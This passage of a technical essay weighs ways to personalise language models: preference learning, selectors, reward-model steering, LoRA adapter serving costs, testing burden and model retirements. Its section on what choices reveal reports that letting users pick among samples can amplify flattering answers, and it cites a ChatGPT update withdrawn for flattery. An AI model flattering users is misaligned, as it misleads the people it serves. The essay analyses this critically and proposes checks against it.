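A provider can learn the average reward across user types by recruiting labellers of every type, having each type judge every pair of responses, and keeping only the unanimous verdicts. If a type's reward for y exceeds its reward for y′ by Δ, the odds that a labeller of that type chooses y are exp(Δ) to 1. Multiplying the odds for all the types gives the odds that a unanimous verdict favours y, which are exp(sum of the Δ's) to 1. The sum is the average gap times the number of types. In a test with three simulated types who preferred different lengths, a model trained this way agreed with the average reward on 71.7%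 of pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO.

This method discards every pair on which the types disagree. The paper proves that with more than three types, any training loss of this kind must discard those pairs to find the best policy. A provider can use all the data by fitting a reward function for each type and averaging the results, but by then it has most of what it needs to offer each type its own model.

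### Programs that choose for the user

A selector saves users from reading several answers, but it has to predict which one they prefer, just as a provider with stored models does.

Suppose a selector picks the right answer with probability a whenever it has both A and B to choose from. Two samples from the 60/40 policy include both answers 48% of the time. The rest of the time the samples are identical, and these cases give 28% of all users their favourite by luck. The total share of users who get their favourite is therefore 0.28 + 0.48a. If a is 65%, the share is 59%, slightly worse than always returning A. A router that chose between two stored models with the same accuracy would satisfy 65%. So when a program does the choosing, two samples lose the advantage they had over two stored models. However, a selector sees the actual responses, which may make its predictions more accurate.

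The loss is also large with more samples. If a user's scores for the samples and the selector's estimates are jointly normal, a selector that orders a random pair correctly with probability a achieves, on average, a fraction sin(π(a − ½)) of the improvement that users would get by choosing for themselves. This fraction is 81% at 80% accuracy, but 39% at the 62.7% accuracy that the modified PReF achieved on PRISM. The true figure for PRISM may be higher, because some apparent errors could come from people choosing inconsistently.

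Instead of picking a finished answer, a program can steer the main model word by word, as PARM does, but with a personal reward model. From the likeliest next words, it picks the one with the highest value of

log π(word) + λ · r(word),

where r is the reward model's score for the text so far with that word added, and λ sets how much the reward counts. Rezk and colleagues tested whether reward models that predict choices well also steer well. They define *policy accuracy* as the share of held-out pairs for which this combined score, added up over the words, is higher for the response the user preferred. The table gives results for simple stylistic preferences between summaries, with a main model of 1.7 billion parameters.

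| Reward model | Accuracy on its own | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRE (personal mixtures of shared rewards) | 83% | 81% |
| A small separate network for each user | 77% | 55% |
| One reward model for everyone | 74% | 60% |
| PReF, modified | 65% | 50% |
| None | – | 65% |

Only LoRE did better than leaving the main model alone. Across all the methods and three sizes of main model, the rank correlation between the two kinds of accuracy (Kendall's τ) was between 0.08 and 0.31, so the better of two reward models was also the better guide only about 54% to 66% of the time. Part of the problem may be that most reward models learn from complete responses but have to score unfinished ones when they steer. However, the problem also occurred with a reward model designed to score text word by word.

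Policy accuracy measures only how well a system ranks existing text. To test what the systems write, Rezk and colleagues had them produce titles for researchers' abstracts and compared the results with the researchers' own titles. With a main model of seven billion parameters, the word-overlap score was 45.5 without steering. It rose to 46.0 with steering, both by a shared reward model that was 85% accurate and by LoRE, which was only 66% accurate on this task. Putting eight relevant examples of the researcher's past choices in the prompt gave 48.9, and randomly chosen examples gave 47.4.

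This supports showing the model a user's past choices, at least for models with three billion parameters or more. The smallest model wrote slightly worse titles when the prompt included examples. Word overlap is also a crude measure of taste. A researcher's earlier titles contain technical terms that are likely to recur, so including those titles could raise the score even if the model learns nothing about the researcher's style.

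Rezk and colleagues did not test selectors that choose among finished samples, a method they consider too slow for personalised text. Such a selector only has to rank complete responses, which is what reward models are trained to do, so it may not fail in the same way. But another of their results applies to any selector. The shared reward model scored the titles it had steered above unsteered ones 99.9% of the time, although the steered titles were barely closer to what the researchers wrote. A provider should therefore not evaluate a selector by its own scores.

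### What a choice reveals

When users choose for themselves, their choices show which of the responses they liked best, but not whether it was true. Someone who asks how to sleep better can tell whether an answer is too long, but usually not whether its advice about caffeine is right. If 10% of a model's samples contain a mistake and users can't spot it, about 10% of the answers they choose will contain one, however many samples they read. The share will be higher if the mistaken answers are more appealing, for instance because they promise quick results.

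Letting users choose among samples can also increase flattery. If one sample in ten flatters the user, and the user always picks a flattering answer when there is one, then 34% of the chosen answers will be flattering with four samples and 65% with ten. Real users are surely less consistent than this, but the risk is real. OpenAI blamed its flattering ChatGPT update on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. That feedback was used in training, though, so the case doesn't show how often people would pick flattery if they could see a plainer answer next to it.

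The experiments on preference learning provide little evidence about this, because they mostly avoid questions where accuracy matters. Pădurean and colleagues asked people about dinner and images. Singh and colleagues deliberately kept to recommendations, such as where to travel, and left out questions about values. They warn that in political contexts, their method could reinforce users' biases and create echo chambers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* cautions more generally that a policy trained on people's choices may not reflect their interests or values.

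One precaution is to check accuracy before users see the options. For their simulations, Zollo and colleagues tried to collect answers that would appeal to different tastes but differ little in misinformation or toxicity. A provider could similarly discard samples that fail a factual check and let users choose among the rest. When learning from users' choices, it could also ignore a choice of a short answer over a long one if the long one was wrong.

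## What each option costs to store, run and check

A provider pays to keep several fine-tuned models available even when no one uses them, but pays for extra samples only when a user sends a prompt. Extra models therefore make more sense for busier services. Disk space is the smallest cost of storing a model. The provider also needs memory on the accelerators (usually GPUs) that run it, enough requests to keep those chips busy, and staff and computing time to retrain and test each version.

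### Disk space and accelerator memory

A model with seven billion parameters takes 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. A LoRA adapter takes far less because, for each matrix W that it changes, it stores only two thin matrices, A and B, whose product the server adds to W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, A and B each have 16 numbers along their shorter side and together hold 131,072. An adapter that changes two such matrices in each of 32 layers has 8.4 million parameters and takes about 17 MB.

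| Models kept | As full copies | As one base model plus adapters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 GB | 14.1 GB |
| 1,000 | 14 TB | 31 GB |
| 1 million | 14 PB | 17 TB |
| 500 million | 7,000 PB | 8.4 PB |

A million adapters of 17 MB each take 17 TB, which fits on a single large hard disk, so disk space doesn't prevent giving every user their own. Adapters can be larger, and *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) puts their usual size at 0.1% to 1% of the base model. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025) considers a model with 200 billion parameters at one byte each. An adapter 1% of that size takes 2 GB, and 500 of them take 1 TB. That is little on disk but a lot to hold in every server's main memory.

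Rewarded soups need even less disk space, because the provider can store a few trained adapters and, for each user, only the coefficients. With three rewards and four bytes per coefficient, the coefficients for a million users take up 12 MB. Running a soup takes more compute than running one of its adapters, because the exact average of two adapters, λ₁A₁B₁ + λ₂A₂B₂, is generally an adapter of twice the rank. A mixture of three rank-16 adapters therefore runs like one adapter of rank 48. If the provider averages full models, each user's mixture is a separate 14 GB model.

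GPU memory is much scarcer than disk space. An 80 GB GPU can hold five full copies of the model, which take up 70 GB. The remaining 10 GB has to hold the *key–value cache*, the intermediate results that a model saves for every token (a word or word fragment) of the conversation so far. In a model built like Llama-7B, each token adds two lists of 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers, or about 0.5 MB. The 17 MB adapter therefore takes as much memory as 32 tokens, or a sentence or two of conversation.

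*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that keeps all adapters in main memory and copies the ones that current requests need to the GPU, where they share a pool of memory with the key-value cache. The number of adapters a server can offer then depends on the size of its main memory, which is cheaper and easier to expand than GPU memory.

### Why separate models waste computing time

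To write one token, a GPU has to read all of the model's parameters from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. It can read them once and use them for many users' requests, which is called *batching*. Chen, Ye and colleagues measured 11 milliseconds to write one token for a single short conversation, and 13 milliseconds to write one token for each of 32 short conversations at once. A token written for one user alone therefore takes about 27 times as much GPU time as one written in a batch of 32. For longer conversations the ratio is 16.

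A provider that splits its traffic among separate models gets smaller batches. If it has only 32 requests at a time and spreads them over 32 models, it loses nearly all the benefit of batching. A large service can fill a batch for each model, so it loses much less.

Adapters let users of different models share a batch. If x stands for the numbers that enter a layer, then

x(W + AB) = xW + xAB.

The GPU computes xW for the whole batch in one operation, then adds xAB for each request's own adapter. Computing xAB takes less than 1% as many multiplications as computing xW. Punica and S-LoRA both do this with custom GPU routines. Punica also loads adapters while the GPU is busy with other requests. Copying an adapter from main memory takes about 2 milliseconds, compared with about 30 milliseconds for a generation step.

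The table shows how many requests per second one GPU handled in Sheng and colleagues' tests with Llama-7B. In the last column, each adapter is merged into its own full copy of the model.

| Adapters | S-LoRA | Separate copies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 7.99 | out of memory |
| 1,000 | 7.64 | out of memory |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | out of memory |

With five models, sharing the base model quadrupled throughput. With only two models, based on the larger Llama-13B, S-LoRA handled 4.49 requests per second and separate copies handled 3.83, so a provider with two popular models loses little throughput by keeping complete copies. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that if a provider adds a single adapter's update AB to the base weights W in advance, the model runs exactly as fast as the base.

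Chen, Ye and colleagues report 12 times the throughput of earlier systems, while adding only 2 milliseconds of delay per token. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a public website that served 25 fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B to thousands of users from one GPU.

### When many adapters share a batch

Later measurements in *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) show a larger overhead in vLLM, a widely used serving program. In batches of 256 requests, raising the number of different adapters from 8 to 128 increased the time per token from 22 to 49 milliseconds for a three-billion-parameter Llama model and from 36 to 80 milliseconds for Mistral-7B.

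The results are consistent if the number of different adapters in a batch matters, rather than the number the provider stores. S-LoRA's throughput levels off because a batch can hold only a limited number of requests, which also limits the number of adapters. Li and colleagues used much bigger batches, which can include more adapters.

They traced much of the slowdown to wasted work. A GPU handles requests in blocks of, for example, 16. In a batch of 256, vLLM sets aside 16 blocks for every adapter, even one with only ten requests, which needs one block. The GPU does no arithmetic in the empty blocks but still has to schedule and check them. With 128 adapters, fitting the blocks to the actual requests multiplied throughput by 2.3 for Llama and 2.4 for Mistral.

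LoRazor gains more speed by dropping a request's adapter partway through the answer and letting the base model finish. The combined speedups were 2.6 and 3.0 times, with an average loss of 2.9% of the adapted models' accuracy. This shortcut may work less well for preferences. Li and colleagues scored answers on mathematics, database queries, medicine and science, where the beginning of an answer may largely determine whether it is correct. A model tuned for brevity also has to stop early, and a wordier base model that took over halfway might keep going.

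A provider with three to six models can largely ignore these problems. With four adapters, LoRazor was only 4% faster than vLLM for Llama and 12% faster for Mistral, so there was little waste to remove. The worst case is giving each user a personal adapter, because nearly every request in a batch then needs a different adapter.

Mixing adapters of different ranks slows serving further, because the GPU routines size their work for the highest rank in the batch. Jaiswal and colleagues found that when rank-8 adapters shared a server with rank-128 adapters, the rank-8 adapters' 95th-percentile wait for a response to begin rose by 84%. A provider that trains its own adapters can avoid this by giving them all the same rank.

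Jaiswal and colleagues also examined a week of traffic at an unnamed company with over a thousand adapters. For one base model, the five most popular adapters received more than 70% of requests, and most of the others received far less than 1% each. They suggest merging the popular adapters into dedicated copies of the model and letting the rest share servers. If users' preferences are as concentrated as this company's traffic, a provider could use dedicated copies for the few common preferences and shared servers for the many rare ones.

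Rarely used adapters can also cause delays. *Block-Diagonal LoRA for Eliminating Communication Overhead in Tensor Parallel LoRA Serving* (2025) reports that loading an adapter from main memory hardly delays an answer, while loading one from disk takes much longer. The system in *Predictive-LoRA* (2025) predicts with 86% accuracy which adapters users will need next and loads them in advance. This cut the typical delay for an adapter that wasn't ready from 68 to 22 milliseconds. With 1,000 adapters, the system handled 145 requests per second, versus 95 for S-LoRA. Few users would notice delays this short, so the main benefit is the higher throughput, which lets the provider use fewer GPUs.

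### Retraining and testing every version

An adapter doesn't fit a new base model of a different shape, and even if the shapes match, its changes may not have the same effect. A provider that upgrades its base model therefore has to retrain all its adapters.

Base models don't last long. OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, about six months after releasing it (OpenAI, 2026). According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic will remove Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API on November 30, 2026, 14 months after the date in the model's full name. PALM needed 11 or 12 training runs to find five good models for HelpSteer. If a provider changed its base model twice a year and repeated the search each time, it would need about two dozen runs a year. It could avoid many of these runs by reusing the old preference weights, but would have to check that they still gave a good portfolio.

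A provider that offers several samples from one model also has to retrain after an upgrade, but only once.

Adapters don't reduce the amount of testing needed, because a 17 MB adapter can change a model's behaviour as much as a 14 GB copy can. To be 95% confident that a model gives a dangerous answer to fewer than one prompt in 10,000, a provider must test about 30,000 prompts and find no dangerous answers. A model that fails on one prompt in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing that test. Testing four models this way takes about 120,000 answers.

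Showing four samples from one model doesn't avoid this, because each sample is another chance for something to go wrong. If the provider wants fewer than one prompt in 10,000 to produce any dangerous answer among the four, each sample may fail only once in 40,000, and confirming that also takes about 120,000 test answers. Using one model does save manual work, because testers who try to provoke bad behaviour don't have to repeat their attempts on four models.

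Soups need the most testing. Weighting three rewards in steps of 0.1 gives 66 mixtures, and testing them all to the same standard would take two million answers. Testing only the trained models isn't enough, as the changing facts in the Malawi summaries showed. A provider could limit users to a few tested mixtures, but that would amount to offering a portfolio.

### What k samples cost

The server has to process the prompt only once, because every sample can start from the same key–value cache. The output grows in proportion to the number of samples, k, so four samples of 500 tokens take 2,000 output tokens, compared with 500 for one answer.

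Users wait hardly any longer for four samples than for one, since the GPU can generate all four in one batch. On a busy server, however, the extra samples take places that other users' requests could have had. Punica limits a batch to 32 requests, so a batch has room for only eight users if each gets four samples. Each extra 500-token sample also needs about 260 MB of cache while the server generates it, as much memory as 15 adapters.

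Asking the model for four different answers in a single output uses about as many tokens as generating four separate samples, but takes four times as long because the model writes the answers one after another. Combining the word probabilities of four models uses about as much computing as four samples but gives the user only one answer. Samples can take much more computing if the model writes hidden reasoning before it answers, unless the provider reuses the same reasoning for all of them. A selector doesn't reduce the computing needed, because the provider still has to generate every sample.

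### An illustrative break-even

Suppose that n extra models cost F dollars each per month, and that the alternative is to give every request k − 1 extra samples of L tokens, at c dollars per token. The two options cost the same when the number of requests per month is

nF / [(k − 1)Lc].

The following figures are invented for illustration. Five extra models at $20,000 a month each cost $100,000 a month. Three extra samples of 500 tokens, at $10 per million tokens, cost 1.5 cents per request. The extra models become cheaper than the extra samples above about 6.7 million requests a month. The table shows how this break-even point moves when one assumption changes.

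| Change | Break-even, requests per month |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7 million |
| Answers have 100 tokens, not 500 | 33 million |
| Only one request in ten gets extra samples | 67 million |
| Two extra models, not five | 2.7 million |
| Each extra model costs $2,000, not $20,000 | 0.67 million |

The monthly charge covers spare capacity, retraining and testing, but not answering requests, which costs about the same whichever model does it. Adapters reduce the need for spare capacity, so they could bring the charge closer to $2,000 if retraining and testing are cheap.

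A service with 500 million users who each type one prompt a week would pay over $30 million a month at these prices for three extra samples per prompt. It would probably generate them only when users ask or when their preferences seem likely to matter. A small company with 100,000 requests a month would pay $1,500 for the samples, much less than the $20,000 for even one extra model.

### The user's time

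A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a 500-token answer has about 375 words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs a minute and a half to read one answer, and another four and a half minutes to read three more. If we value time at $10 an hour, those extra four and a half minutes are worth 75 cents, or 50 times the cost of generating the samples. At the break-even of 6.7 million requests, users who read everything would spend 500,000 hours a month on the extra answers.

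People skim, so they can choose between samples fastest when the samples differ in obvious ways, such as length or tone. Choosing between a one-sentence answer about sleep and a structured plan takes a second or two, but choosing between two plans with different advice takes much longer.

Some of this effort is useful. Ghosh and colleagues argue that a single polished answer encourages people to stop thinking, and that comparing several perspectives could restore some of the effort that learning and judgement require. They call for experiments to test whether it does. Their argument applies better to a political or personal question than to a request for a bedtime routine.

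People will compare a fair number of options when paid. Zhang and colleagues' participants each chose among four responses 20 times, and some of Pădurean and colleagues' participants made 20 comparisons for a single request. An unpaid user with a quick question will probably read fewer answers. Pictures are easier to compare, which may be why Midjourney offers several for each request while most chatbots show one answer.

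### What providers do

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) separates the cost of storing a model from the cost of running it. Anthropic promised to keep the parameters of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists, and called this a "small and low-cost first step". It said it has to retire old models because the cost and complexity of keeping them publicly available grow "roughly linearly" with their number.

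Anthropic has since made one exception. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, to developers. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it gave the model's popularity with users and researchers as one reason, and declined to promise the same for other models.

Kim and colleagues cite this update as evidence that maintaining many models is expensive. But Anthropic was describing complete models from different generations, which can't share a base. S-LoRA's results show that serving costs need not grow linearly with the number of models when they differ only in their adapters, although testing costs still might.

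Some users care strongly about which model they use. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the choice of older models from ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that users complained about being forced onto the new model, and that some said the change had disrupted their work. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI changed its mind within 24 hours and restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI later said some of these subscribers had wanted more time to move tasks such as creative ideation to another model.

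OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026. The company's reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose it on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure understates demand because most users could not choose the model. Only paying subscribers had the menu of models, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some people cared enough to build their own versions before the model disappeared.

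Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, so the cost of running it may not have been the only reason OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. Users' attachment to GPT-4o is also questionable evidence for giving users the model they prefer, because The Decoder describes it as known for a people-pleasing style, and OpenAI had withdrawn a GPT-4o update for flattery in April 2025.

OpenAI has continued to retire models from ChatGPT, including three versions of GPT-5.1 on March 11, 2026 (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). It lets organisations switch some older models back on, but only for a limited transition period (*Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*). Users who prefer a particular model should therefore expect to lose access to it.

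Providers can offer a choice of styles without keeping more models. Thurrott mentions that GPT-5.2, the successor OpenAI was promoting when it retired GPT-4o, offered more customization. A provider can implement a personality setting without training by adding an instruction to the prompt. An instruction of more than 32 tokens takes more GPU memory than the 17 MB adapter, but users with the same setting can share its cache. Prompted personalities may also fade. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models drifted from their assigned persona within about eight turns. An adapter might hold a style for longer because the server applies it to every token.

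Ghosh and colleagues report that popular chatbots still use a single default persona, usually a friendly assistant. They propose showing several personas side by side, or letting users show and hide them. One model can usually produce all of them, so the provider would pay for extra output but not for extra models. If users could choose when to open the other answers, the provider could wait to generate each one until then.
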